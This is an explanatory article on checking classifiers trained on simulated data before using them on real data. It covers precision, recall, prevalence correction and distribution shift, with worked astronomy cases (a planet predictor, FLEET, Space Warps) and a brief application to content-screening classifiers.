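# Validating classifiers trained on simulated data before use on real data

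## What is being validated, and why is a simulated test set not enough?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns items to classes, such as stars and galaxies, or spam and ordinary mail. Developers usually build one by training it on many labelled examples, which are items whose class they already know. A learning algorithm adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels. When real labelled examples are scarce, developers often generate them with a physical simulation or, for text, a language model. Validating such a classifier means finding out how often it will be right on the real data it was built for.

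Astronomers have used classifiers of this sort since the 1990s. SExtractor, a program that finds and measures objects in telescope images, includes one called CLASS_STAR that separates stars from galaxies. *Star-galaxy classification in the Dark Energy Survey Y1 dataset* (Sevilla-Noarbe, Hoyle and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a neural network trained on a large simulation of star and galaxy images. It uses a few measurements of each object's size and brightness to compute a score between 0 and 1, which is high for objects that look like stars. To turn scores into decisions, a user picks a threshold and counts every object that scores above it as positive. Either class can be called "positive", depending on which is convenient, and the Dark Energy Survey paper sometimes uses the term for stars and sometimes for galaxies.

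### The basic measures

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 items, of which 100 really are positive, and the user sets the threshold at 0.5. The numbers here are invented. A table that sets the classifier's decisions against the truth goes by the name of confusion matrix:

| | Score above threshold | Score below threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really positive | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
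| Really negative | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The prevalence, the share of real positives among all items, is 100 in 1,000, or 10 per cent. Precision, which astronomers call purity, is the share of flagged items that really are positive, here 80 of 125, or 64 per cent. Recall, which they call completeness, is the share of real positives that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 per cent. The flag rate is the share of all items that the classifier flags, here 125 of 1,000, or 12.5 per cent.

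Many papers also report accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. Accuracy here is 93.5 per cent, which is less impressive than it sounds because a program that flagged nothing would reach 90 per cent.

All of these figures belong to one threshold. With the same invented classifier, a user who moves it might see this:

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Flag rate |
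|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 135 | 40% | 90% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 64% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 9 | 87% | 60% | 1% | 6.9% |

As the threshold rises, recall, false positive rate and flag rate can only fall or stay the same, because no new items are flagged. Precision usually rises, because a working classifier drops negatives faster than positives, but it can also fall slightly. If the next item to fall below the threshold after the last row is a real positive, precision goes from 60 in 69 to 59 in 68. When the threshold is low enough that everything counts as positive, recall is 100 per cent and precision equals the prevalence, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes.

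The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves this. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one has 0.5. Because the AUROC summarizes all thresholds in one number, it does not determine the precision or recall a user will get at the threshold in use.

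A classifier's AUROC may not show how well it performs at the threshold used in practice. Sevilla-Noarbe and colleagues compared several classifiers in a patch of sky where sharp Hubble Space Telescope images supplied the true classes. One of them, CONCENTRATION, had an AUROC of 0.938, against 0.957 for the best. When the researchers set every threshold so that 99 per cent of the objects classified as galaxies were galaxies, CONCENTRATION did better than expected from its AUROC. AUROC can be even more misleading when positives are rare. As *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains, a large number of false positives divided by a far larger number of negatives is still a low false positive rate, so the AUROC can look excellent while most of the cases flagged as positive are negative.

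### Why developers train on simulated data

One reason to use simulated data is that real positives are few and hard to label. *Supernova Photometric Classification Pipelines Trained on Spectroscopically Classified Supernovae* (Villar, Berger and colleagues, 2019) uses data from a telescope survey that had found 5,235 likely supernovae (exploding stars). Astronomers traditionally identify a supernova's type from its spectrum (its light spread out by wavelength), but recording one takes scarce time on large telescopes. The survey team had usable spectra for 513 supernovae, of which 357 were of a single type, Ia, and only 17 were of the rarest type in the sample. Most earlier attempts to tell the less common types apart had therefore used simulated supernovae for both training and testing. Planet hunters also have few confirmed cases, so they simulate planets.

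Sometimes nobody can obtain the true label. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, and Zhao and Ting (2026) note in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* that detailed simulations often serve as ground truth in that field. A simulated galaxy's true physical properties are known because the simulation produced them along with the image.

Real text can be hard to collect because what people write to an AI system is often private, and because gathering real examples of the most harmful material, such as working instructions for a weapon, is itself dangerous. Developers of safety classifiers, which screen such text, have turned to synthetic examples partly for these reasons.

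### What a test within the simulation measures

Researchers usually generate one large set of simulated examples, shuffle it, train the classifier on one part and compute the measures above on the rest. This test is useful because a classifier that has only memorised its training set will fail it, and because every label is correct by construction, which is seldom true of real data. A classifier that does badly even on this test is hardly worth pursuing.

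The held-out examples, however, came from the same simulation as the training examples and share all its mistakes and omissions. For example, the organisers of the Supernova Photometric Classification Challenge, a public contest held in 2010, released 20,000 simulated supernovae. Villar and colleagues point out that 800 light curves (records of brightness over time) of Type IIn came from only two templates, and 3,200 of Type Ibc from sixteen, with some added variation in colour and brightness. If a contestant holds back a random fifth of the data, about 160 Type IIn curves land in the test set, all made from the same two templates as the 640 in the training set. A classifier can then score well by recognising those two templates. The error bar on its score will reflect a sample of 160, but for judging whether real Type IIn supernovae look like the simulated ones, the sample size is closer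 to two. Villar and colleagues expect accuracy estimates for methods that rely on this data set to be too high for such types. They infer this from how the organisers built the set, and did not measure the size of the effect.

The point can be put in symbols. Write *x* for an item, *y* for its true class (1 if positive) and *s(x)* for its score. The simulation draws pairs of *x* and *y* from a distribution P_sim, and the world draws them from P_real. At a threshold *t*, the test within the simulation estimates

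P_sim(*y* = 1 | *s(x)* > *t*),

which is the precision on simulated data. The user needs

P_real(*y* = 1 | *s(x)* > *t*).

A larger simulated test set reduces the uncertainty in the classifier's precision on simulated data, but not in its precision on real data. The two precisions agree if the simulation matches the world in the respects that the classifier relies on, and testing on simulated data cannot reveal whether it does. Zhao and Ting write that a model trained on synthetic data alone "learns the simulator as much as the ...".

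*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a self-driving car company that wanted a roadside detector and added images from a game engine to its training data. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. The example is an anecdote, with no company named and no figures given, but the cause of the failure is clear.

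*Simulation-Based Pretraining and Domain Adaptation for Astronomical Time Series* (2025) reports models that estimate redshift, a measure of distance, from the changing brightness of short-lived astronomical objects. The best model reached an R² (the share of the variation that its estimates account for) of 0.580 on simulated data and 0.431 on real observations from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey that scans the sky repeatedly. These models estimate a number rather than a class, but the drop is several times the stated uncertainties, and a test within the simulation cannot reveal this kind of drop.

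A test on real data is therefore a separate step, and the choice of real data matters. Zhao and Ting want the test data held out by instrument, population or signal quality, because a random split preserves any peculiarities in how the survey chose its targets. Such a test can also show whether a remedy works. *J-PAS* (2026) reports that a classifier for stars, galaxies and quasars had an accuracy of 0.917 on held-out observations, which rose to 0.952 after its developers adapted it to the real survey. The labels in a real test are imperfect, however. When Sevilla-Noarbe and colleagues checked their Hubble-based classes against spectra, about 5 per cent of the stars had been labelled as galaxies and about 2 per cent of the galaxies as stars, with the disagreements among the faintest objects.

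### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or test a classifier and the data it is used on. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sort these shifts by which part of the joint distribution of items and classes changes. That distribution equals P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*), where P(*y*) is the share of each class and P(*x* | *y*) is the distribution of features within a class. It also equals P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*), where P(*x*) is the distribution of features across all items and P(*y* | *x*) gives the chance that an item with features *x* is positive.

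In label shift, also known as prior probability shift, P(*y*) changes while P(*x* | *y*) stays fixed. Positives become rarer or commoner but look the same as before. The balance of stars and galaxies in a telescope image, for instance, depends on where the telescope points, because stars crowd together towards the plane of the Milky Way. Recall and false positive rate survive this kind of shift, since each concerns one class only. Precision does not. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *π*,

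precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) expresses the same dependence in terms of the ratio of positives to negatives. For the invented classifier at threshold 0.5, *r* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.05. At the original prevalence of 10 per cent, the formula gives a precision of 64 per cent, which matches the confusion matrix. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, it gives 14 per cent. This problem often arises in content screening, because developers like to test on many bad examples and real traffic contains few. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) describes a scam email filter whose recall and false positive rate look desirable, and finds that a flagged message has only a 0.09 probability of being a scam.

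Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*), the distribution of inputs, while P(*y* | *x*) stays fixed. In the supernova survey of Villar and colleagues, the limit for taking spectra, which supply the labels, was about 1.5 magnitudes shallower than the limit for detecting objects, so the faintest labelled supernovae were about four times as bright as the faintest detectable ones. A classifier trained on the labelled supernovae will therefore meet many dimmer objects with noisier light curves. For text, González and colleagues cite Twitter's decision in 2017 to raise the limit on a tweet from 140 to 280 characters. The extra length doesn't change whether a tweet is abusive, but a filter trained only on short tweets would have had few long examples to learn from. Covariate shift can change every performance measure, because each is now averaged over a different mix of easy and hard items.

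Concept shift means that P(*y* | *x*) itself changes, so that the same item counts as positive under one definition and negative under another. In the Dark Energy Survey comparison, labels from Hubble images group quasars (the bright cores of distant galaxies) with stars because both look like points, while labels from spectra separate them because quasars lie outside the Milky Way. In content screening, the usual cause is a policy change. If a platform that removed only explicit threats decides to remove veiled ones too, posts containing veiled threats change from negatives to positives. If the posts themselves stay the same, so do their scores and the flag rate, and the change in precision and recall can't be detected from the classifier's output.

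Simulated and real data seldom differ in only one of these ways. *From Simulations to Surveys* (2025) reports that simulated galaxy images differ from real ones in blur, noise and background, and in which galaxies they include and in what proportions. Blur alone can make a small galaxy look like a star, which changes both the inputs and how likely each class is for a given appearance.

Users also cannot always tell these kinds of shift apart. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Suppose the invented classifier, which flagged 12.5 per cent of items in testing, flags 20 per cent of real items. Positives may have doubled to 200 in 1,000, in which case the classifier catches 160 of them, wrongly flags 40 of the 800 negatives, and has a precision of 80 per cent.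 Alternatively, there may still be 100 positives, of which it catches 80, while a new sort of harmless item has raised the false positives to 120. Precision is then 40 per cent. Both cases produce 200 flags, so someone has to label a sample of the flagged items to find out which one holds.

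## What does 99 per cent precision on simulated data show?

Labelling a sample of flagged items is sometimes not feasible. Davoult, Eltschinger and Alibert (2025), in *Earth-like planet predictor*, built a classifier that predicts which stars have an undetected Earth-like planet, and checking even one prediction can take years of telescope time. They report a precision of up to 0.99, measured entirely on simulated planetary systems. However, they published complete confusion matrices, so anyone can compute the recall and false positive rate and see how much of the 0.99 is due to the classifier and how much to the simulated population.

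### How the planet classifier works

Davoult and colleagues call a planet Earth-like if it has between 0.5 and 3 times the Earth's mass and an equilibrium temperature (an estimate from its distance and its star's luminosity) between 160 and 510 kelvin. Around a star like the Sun, this covers orbits from 0.39 to 3.9 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, a much broader zone than the usual habitable zone. Venus would qualify. The team widened the zone partly to get more positives and a better balanced data set, so the share of simulated planets that count as Earth-like depends partly on how they defined the term.

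Only 24 of the roughly 4,900 planetary systems known in July 2024 had a known planet that fits the definition. That is far too few to train on, so the team used the Bern model, a simulation of planet formation developed at the University of Bern. Each run starts with 20 planetary embryos in a disc of gas and small rocky or icy bodies. For 20 million simulated years, the embryos gather material, migrate, collide and sometimes eject each other from the system. The model then simulates the planets as they cool and contract for 10 billion years. The team had 24,365 simulated systems around stars of one solar mass, 14,559 around stars of 0.5 solar masses and 14,958 around stars of 0.2 solar masses.

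A simulation lists every planet in a system, but an astronomer knows only the ones that instruments have picked up. To imitate this, the team hid all planets below a simulated detection limit. A planet pulls its star back and forth as it orbits, and the limit is on the speed of that wobble in metres per second:

*K* = 0.64 *M*ₚ / (*P*^(1/3) *M*★^(2/3)).

Here *M*ₚ is the planet's mass in Earth masses, *P* its orbital period in days and *M*★ the star's mass in solar masses. (The paper prints the power of *P* with the wrong sign, but its limits match the formula above.) The limit is 0.43 metres per second for solar-mass stars, and 0.76 and 1.55 for the smaller stars. Each is the wobble caused by a planet of three Earth masses at the inner edge of the zone. Every Earth-like planet therefore stays hidden, and the classifier has to infer its presence from the other planets.

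It does this using the mass and orbital period of the innermost detectable planet and the system's "architecture". Architecture has five classes: a single visible planet, several planets all below 20 Earth masses, and three kinds of system with at least one heavier planet, in which masses rise outwards, fall outwards or follow no trend. According to an earlier study by the same group, simulated systems with an Earth-like planet tend to consist of small planets, and systems with giant planets are less likely to have an Earth-like one.

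The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. A decision tree classifies an example through a short series of yes-or-no questions about its features. This forest has 500 trees, each at most five questions deep and fitted to a different subset of the training data. The score is the share of trees that vote "yes". Normally a simple majority decides, but the team also tried thresholds of 70, 80 and 90 per cent, because telescope time is scarce and they would rather miss a planet than search for one that isn't there.

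They divided each population into systems with an Earth-like planet and systems without one, then put 80 per cent of each group in the training set and 20 per cent in the test set. This is sound practice for a test within the simulation. It also gives the test set the same prevalence of systems with an Earth-like planet as the training set, whatever the prevalence is among real stars.

### What the confusion matrices contain

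The test set for solar-mass stars has 4,074 systems, of which 3,045 have an Earth-like planet. Davoult and colleagues give the counts and the precision, and the recall and false positive rate follow from the counts:

| Votes required | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,807 | 238 | 205 | 824 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 19.9% |
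| 70% | 2,684 | 361 | 84 | 945 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 8.2% |
| 80% | 2,639 | 406 | 62 | 967 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 6.0% |
| 90% | 2,501 | 544 | 18 | 1,011 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.7% |

This is a strong result within the simulation. At the strictest threshold, the forest still finds four in five of the systems with an Earth-like planet and wrongly flags fewer than one in fifty of the others. Precision reflects little of the improvement, rising only from 0.93 to 0.99 while the false positive rate falls to less than a tenth of its starting value. Because 75 per cent of the systems have an Earth-like planet, flagging every system would already give a precision of 0.75, which leaves little room for precision to rise.

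The forest for stars of 0.5 solar masses has a respectable precision, but choosing systems at random would do almost as well. At a simple majority, its precision is 0.77 in the paper (the counts give 0.765), and 1,544 of the 2,033 test systems, a proportion of 0.76, have an Earth-like planet. The forest finds 98 per cent of these because it flags nearly every system, 1,982 in all. It also flags 466 of the 489 systems without an Earth-like planet, a false positive rate of 95 per cent.

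Raising the threshold to 70 per cent hardly helps. Raising it from 70 to 80 per cent cuts the number of flagged systems from 1,921 to 233, so 1,688 systems, or more than four in five, have scores in that range. About 74 per cent of them have an Earth-like planet, which is close to the overall prevalence, so for most systems of this kind the score adds almost no information beyond the base rate. Above 80 per cent, the forest's precision is 0.97, but its recall falls to 15 per cent.

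The University of Bern's *Where to find the next Earth*, a press release of April 2025, presents the main result under the heading "99% accuracy of the new model". Accuracy is a different measure from precision, and the two can differ widely. At the 90 per cent threshold, the counts give an accuracy of 86 per cent for solar-mass stars, 33 per cent for stars of 0.5 solar masses and 88 per cent for stars of 0.2 solar masses. The 33 per cent is low because the cautious threshold misses many positives, which the team had decided to accept.

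### Whether the test data influenced the design

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of performance only if nobody has used it to make choices about the classifier. Davoult and colleagues compared four sets of features by their confusion matrices on held-out systems, and kept the set that did slightly better than the rest. They then reported that set's matrices, with one trivial difference, as the performance of a forest trained on all three populations together. They therefore used the same held-out systems both to choose the features and to report the precision. Measuring the precision on a third portion of the data, set aside until the end, would have avoided this.

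The resulting bias is probably tiny. At the 90 per cent threshold, all four feature sets had precisions of 0.98 or 0.99. The winning set flagged 715 systems, enough that chance alone moves a precision of 0.99 by only about 0.3 percentage points. Picking the best of four equally good sets would inflate the figure by roughly the same amount. The solar-mass forest has a separate test set, though some systems may appear in both. Reusing a test set biases the result more when researchers compare hundreds of variants or have only a few dozen test items.

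### From simulated systems to real ones

The team then applied the forests to 1,567 known systems from a public catalogue, each with at least one planet whose mass had been measured. For each system they used the forest trained on the nearest stellar mass and applied the same detection limit. The share of "yes" votes exceeded 90 per cent in 51 systems. The team removed binary stars, because the Bern model produces only single ones, which left 44 systems. The paper's abstract gives this number as eight, probably left over from an earlier draft, but its results section and a later conference abstract by Davoult and colleagues both give 44.

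Nobody knows how many of the 44 really have an Earth-like planet. Even within the simulation, the 0.99 describes only part of the list, because 18 of the 44 candidates come from the forest for the smallest stars:

| Stellar mass (Sun = 1) | Prevalence in simulated test set | Share flagged in simulated test set | Real systems | Final candidates | Candidates as share of real systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
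| 1 | 75% | 62% | 1,025 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 9% | 342 | 19 | 5.6% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 1.7% | 200 | 18 | 9.0% |

The forest for the smallest stars flagged 17 test systems, 16 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 0.94. The forests for the other two groups both have a precision of 0.99.

In the simulation, the forest for solar-mass stars flags 62 per cent of systems and the forest for the smallest stars flags under 2 per cent. Among real systems the order reverses. A lower prevalence of Earth-like planets may not be enough to explain the drop among solar-mass stars. If the forest had the same recall and false positive rate on real systems as in the simulation, then even a sample with no Earth-like planets should produce false positives at a rate of 1.7 per cent, or about 18 among 1,025 systems. The forest flagged between seven and 14, depending on how many of the seven binaries belonged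 to this group. Taken at face value, that would mean almost none of these stars has an Earth-like planet.

A more likely explanation is that the real systems differ from the simulated ones in the features the forest uses. The catalogue favours planets that are easy to detect, which around a Sun-like star means heavy ones, and the forest is less likely to select systems with heavy planets. Astronomers can find lighter planets around small stars, because a given planet makes a small star wobble more. Real detection is also less consistent. In the simulation, every planet that makes its star wobble by more than 0.43 metres per second is detectable, whereas Davoult and colleagues acknowledge that real detections depend on factors such as how active the star is and how often someone observes it. Eleven of the 44 candidates have names from OGLE and KMT, surveys that discover planets when one star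 passes in front of another and briefly magnifies its light. Such an event can reveal one distant planet and miss closer ones, in which case the "innermost detectable planet" is just the only one astronomers happened to find.

HIP 41378, one of the seven solar-mass candidates, received 97 per cent of the votes. Astronomers know the radii of four of its planets but not their masses, and the forest uses only planets with known masses. Davoult and colleagues write that the forest would not have flagged the system if precise masses for these four had been available.

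### The stability check

The team also tested whether each candidate system has room for another planet. Two planets on neighbouring orbits disturb each other if they are too close for their masses. Astronomers usually measure this spacing by dividing the gap between the orbits by the mutual Hill radius, a distance that grows with the planets' combined mass relative to the star. In a system of two planets, the team required a gap of more than 7.1 mutual Hill radii. With more planets, the gaps on either side of the hypothetical planet had to add up to more than 18. All of the 44 systems passed except HIP 41378 and GJ 273. Davoult and colleagues conclude that this 95.5 per cent pass rate highlights "the effectiveness of our model".

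The check is weak evidence that the forest's predictions hold for real systems. It shows that an Earth-like planet could survive in these systems, but not whether one formed. The team also doesn't report running the check on the 1,500 or so rejected systems, so there is no comparison group. If those systems pass at a similar rate, the result isn't evidence for the forest's predictions. A system with one known planet, well away from the temperate zone, has room for another whatever the forest predicts, and the features the forest selects for (few planets, mostly light ones) also leave room.

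A more direct test would take the 24 systems already known to have an Earth-like planet, leave that planet out of the input, and count how many of the systems the forest flags. This would roughly measure recall on real data, but not precision. The paper doesn't report such a test either.

### The authors' own caveats

Davoult and colleagues are more careful than the press release. They say the tool is useful if the Bern model adequately describes real systems, and they list where it doesn't. The model makes at least 1.7 times too many planets per system, puts planets closer to their stars than astronomers observe, gets the distribution of masses somewhat wrong, and makes too many planets whose orbital periods form simple ratios. Real systems with a giant planet far out are more likely to have a super-Earth (a planet somewhat heavier than the Earth) close in, and the model reproduces this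 link only weakly.

They argue that the simulated populations are realistic enough for the purpose because they are realistic at the level of whole systems, though less so for individual planets. This argument works better for architecture, which is a property of the whole system, than for the forest's other two features, the mass and period of the innermost planet, which the model gets less right. The excess of planets also suggests that the simulation contains too many Earth-like ones, although their true prevalence can't be worked out from the factor of 1.7.

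The team also names the size of the training set as a limitation, because each run of the Bern model takes days or weeks. According to NCCR PlanetS (2025), the Swiss research network behind the work, Alibert, Davoult and a colleague have since trained an AI model that computes a planetary system in seconds, a million times faster than before. This makes it possible to train forests on far more examples. But the AI model was trained on the Bern model's output, so it has the same surplus of planets and other errors.

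Davoult and colleagues recommend observing the 44 systems because either outcome would be informative, and failures would show where the Bern model goes wrong. If the classifier were as precise on real stars as on the three simulated test sets, only one or two of the 44 systems would lack an Earth-like planet, so even a handful of confirmed absences would be evidence that it is less precise on real stars. But confirming an absence is hard. The lightest planet that fits the definition, at the outer edge of the zone around a Sun-like star, takes nearly eight years to orbit and moves its star by about 0.02 metres per second, a twentieth of the simulated detection limit.

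### Precision at other prevalences

Even without new observations, one can calculate what a different prevalence would do to the 0.99. The formula from the previous section follows from a simple count. Among *N* systems with prevalence *π*, a forest with recall *r* and false positive rate *f* correctly flags *rπN* and wrongly flags *f*(1 − *π*)*N*. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels:

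precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use in one's head:

precision / (1 − precision) = [*π* / (1 − *π*)] × [*r* / *f*].

The left side is the odds that a flagged item is positive, and the first factor on the right is the odds before classification. So a flag multiplies the odds by *r*/*f*, which depends only on the classifier and its threshold. For the solar-mass forest with a threshold of 90 per cent of votes, *r* is 0.821 and *f* is 0.0175, so *r*/*f* is about 47. In the simulation, odds of roughly 3 to 1 become 139 to 1, which is a precision of 0.99. If only one star in ten had an Earth-like planet, the odds would start at 1 to 9 and rise to about 5 to 1.

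| Votes required | *r*/*f* | Precision at 75% prevalence (simulated) | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 10.8 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 14.4 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 47 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.32 |

The 50 and 90 per cent vote thresholds give similar precision at the simulated prevalence, but at a prevalence of 1 per cent, precision is about seven times higher with the 90 per cent threshold. Precision is also misleading for comparing forests tested at different prevalences. At the 90 per cent threshold, the forest for the smallest stars has a precision of 0.94, against 0.99 for the other two, but only 14 per cent of its test systems were positive. Its *r*/*f* is about 100, twice that of the solar-mass forest, and at a prevalence of 75 per cent its precision would be above 0.99. This comparison is rough because it rests on a single false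 positive. By contrast, the forest for stars of 0.5 solar masses has an *r*/*f* of 1.03 at a simple majority, so a flag from it barely changes the odds.

The calculation shows that a change in prevalence alone can lower the precision from 0.99 to 0.32, even if the simulation is otherwise perfect. The figures of 0.84 and 0.32 are not predictions for the 1,025 real solar-mass systems. Astronomers don't agree on how common such planets are, and estimating prevalence from unlabelled data is a separate problem. The formula also assumes that recall and false positive rate stay the same on real data, and the flag rates above suggest that they don't. A classifier with low precision can still be useful. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, a list that is 32 per cent correct is 32 times as precise as one chosen at random.

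### The correction in a supernova search

Some astronomers make this correction before they publish. *FLEET* (Gomez, Berger and colleagues, 2020) describes a random forest that uses an object's changing brightness and its position relative to its host galaxy to pick out hydrogen-poor superluminous supernovae, explosions up to a hundred times as luminous as ordinary supernovae. The classifier was trained mainly on real objects, 1,813 of them with spectra, so the main issue is prevalence rather than the realism of a simulation. Astronomers like to take spectra of unusual objects, so superluminous supernovae made up 8.6 per cent of the sample, compared with only about 1.5 per cent of what a telescope survey finds.

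Gomez and colleagues therefore distinguish "classifier purity", the precision on their own sample, from "observed purity", the precision to expect in a survey. To get the second, they multiply the false positives of each type *i* by a weight

*η*ᵢ = (*N*_SLSN × *f*ᵢ) / (*N*ᵢ × *f*_SLSN),

in which *N* is the number of objects of a type in the sample and *f* (here not the false positive rate) is that type's share of a real survey. The subscript SLSN stands for the superluminous supernovae they want. Observed purity is then the number of true positives divided by the true positives plus the weighted false positives. With only one type of negative, this reduces to the prevalence formula.

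Each type of negative needs its own weight because the sample distorts their frequencies by different amounts. The sample had 156 superluminous supernovae and 800 ordinary Type Ia supernovae, or about one to five, while a survey would find about one to fifty. Each Type Ia that FLEET mistakes for a superluminous supernova therefore counts as about ten false positives. Hydrogen-rich superluminous supernovae, which resemble the target more closely, were also over-represented in the sample, and the published rates give them a weight of only about two. A single false positive rate for all negatives would miss this difference and be wrong whenever the mix of negatives changed.

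After the correction, objects that FLEET gave a probability above 0.5 had an expected purity of about 50 per cent and a completeness of 30 to 40 per cent. At the best threshold, the expected purity was about 85 per cent and the completeness about 20 per cent. A purity of 50 per cent is 33 times the 1.5 per cent that random selection would achieve, though it is well below the planet forest's 99 per cent.

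The team also checked the prediction against real observations. In *The First Two Years of FLEET*, Gomez, Berger and colleagues (2022) report a purity of 84.6 per cent for the version that uses the first 20 days of data, against a predicted 50. The version that waits 70 days reached 77.8 per cent, against a predicted 59, but this figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 14 true and four false positives. More importantly, team members inspected every candidate before they requested a spectrum, and they did not observe everything above the threshold. This seems more likely to have raised the measured purity than lowered it, since the 2020 paper recommends inspection by eye to remove obvious mistakes, although Gomez and colleagues suggest it may have lowered it. The 84.6 per cent therefore reflects the combined performance of FLEET and its astronomers. The team could give only an upper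 limit on completeness, about 33 per cent for the 20-day version and 30 per cent for the 70-day version, because nobody knows how many superluminous supernovae all the searches missed.

### The correction in a search for gravitational lenses

*Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which the classifier was a group of some 37,000 volunteers, who searched about 430,000 small images from one sky survey for gravitational lenses. A gravitational lens is a galaxy or cluster massive enough to bend the light of an object behind it into arcs or multiple images. Between the real images, the website showed training images, some with a simulated lens added and others, called duds, that experts had judged to contain no lens.

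Software estimated each volunteer's recall and false positive rate from the training images, then combined the volunteers' votes with the odds formula. Every image started with a probability of 2 in 10,000 of containing a lens, and each vote for "lens" multiplied the odds by that volunteer's *r*/*f*. If a volunteer spots 90 per cent of lenses and wrongly marks 10 per cent of empty images, *r*/*f* is 9. Six "lens" votes in a row from such volunteers would lift an image above the project's detection threshold, a probability of 0.95.

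The training set for the first stage had 5,712 simulated lenses and 450 duds, a prevalence of over 90 per cent, so raw precision on it would not have indicated precision on the survey. Marshall and colleagues therefore rescaled the precision to the survey, where they expected about 90 lenses among 430,000 images. They multiplied the number of lenses by the recall and the number of images by the false positive rate. This gave a completeness of 94 per cent and a purity of 15 per cent, far below the 95 per cent purity that the threshold seems to imply. The scores behave like probabilities only if the volunteers' errors are independent and the training images are typical, and the team notes that volunteers could discuss images with each other before voting.

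Even a purity of 15 per cent was too optimistic. Ninety lenses at 94 per cent completeness and 15 per cent purity imply a list of about 560 images, but the first stage left 3,381. If all 90 expected lenses were among them, the purity was under 3 per cent. The false positive rate had probably been underestimated. A purity of 15 per cent requires a rate of about 0.1 per cent, and 450 duds are too few to measure that reliably, since a single mistake would give a rate of 0.2 per cent. The duds were also too easy to reject, because for this stage the experts had removed anything that could pass for a lens, including spiral arms and merging galaxies, and the team expected such objects among the candidates. For the second stage, the team used false positives from the first as duds.

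Completeness on simulated lenses didn't carry over to real ones either. *Space Warps II* (More, Verma and colleagues, 2015) compared the project's finds with lenses that earlier searches of the same survey had found, and reported that the volunteers had recovered about 65 per cent of them. Using only the votes of expert volunteers would have raised this to 80 per cent but lowered purity. The 65 per cent describes the whole search and the 94 per cent only its first stage, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap was to be expected because the team had removed simulated lenses that were hard to see. The simulated images were meant to teach beginners, and the team had warned that completeness for real lenses would be lower. Rescaling for prevalence corrects the ratio of positives to negatives, but it can't correct for simulated positives that are too easy to spot or for negatives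 that are too easy to rule out.

### What the formula means for content screening

Harmful messages can be much rarer than planets or lenses. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a safety classifier has the same recall and false positive rate as the solar-mass forest at its strictest threshold. Among a million messages, the classifier catches 82 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags about 17,500 harmless ones. Its precision is just under 0.5 per cent, so a reviewer would read more than 200 flagged messages for each harmful one. On a test set in which three-quarters of the messages were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 99 per cent.

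For half of the classifier's flags to be right at that recall, its false positive rate would have to be about one in 12,000. At that rate, a test with 10,000 harmless messages would produce less than one false positive on average, too few to distinguish an adequate classifier from one several times worse. As the easy duds in Space Warps showed, those messages would also need to include some that resemble harmful ones, in the proportion that people actually write them.

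## What can be checked on real data before anyone labels it?

Unlabelled real items are usually plentiful. A telescope survey or a chat service records far more than anyone could classify by hand. A developer can run a trained classifier on these items and compare the results with those on simulated data, or compare the real items directly with the simulated ones. These checks take little effort, and some of them can show that a simulated test set is unrepresentative. But to estimate precision or recall on real data from these checks, the developer has to assume something about how the simulation differs from the world.

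### Comparing flag rates

The simplest check is to compare how often the classifier flags simulated and real items. Around solar-mass stars, the planet forests of Davoult and colleagues flagged 62 per cent of simulated items and 0.7 per cent of real ones. Around the smallest stars, they flagged 1.7 per cent of simulated items and 9 per cent of real ones. These percentages are calculated from the published counts, as Davoult and colleagues don't make this comparison.

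Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The standard error of a share *p* among *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the smallest stars, this gives 0.4 percentage points for the 973 simulated systems and 2.0 for the 200 real ones, so the gap of about 7 points is about 3.5 times its standard error. For solar-mass stars, the gap is more than 70 times its standard error.

Such a gap shows that the real planetary systems differ from the simulated ones in the features the forest uses. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the same reasoning for a hypothetical pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1 per cent of chest X-rays for several months and then 5 per cent in January. Since the classifier is the same, the X-rays must have changed. The gap doesn't show that the precision on real systems is below 0.99, because all seven solar-mass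 candidates could still have an Earth-like planet.

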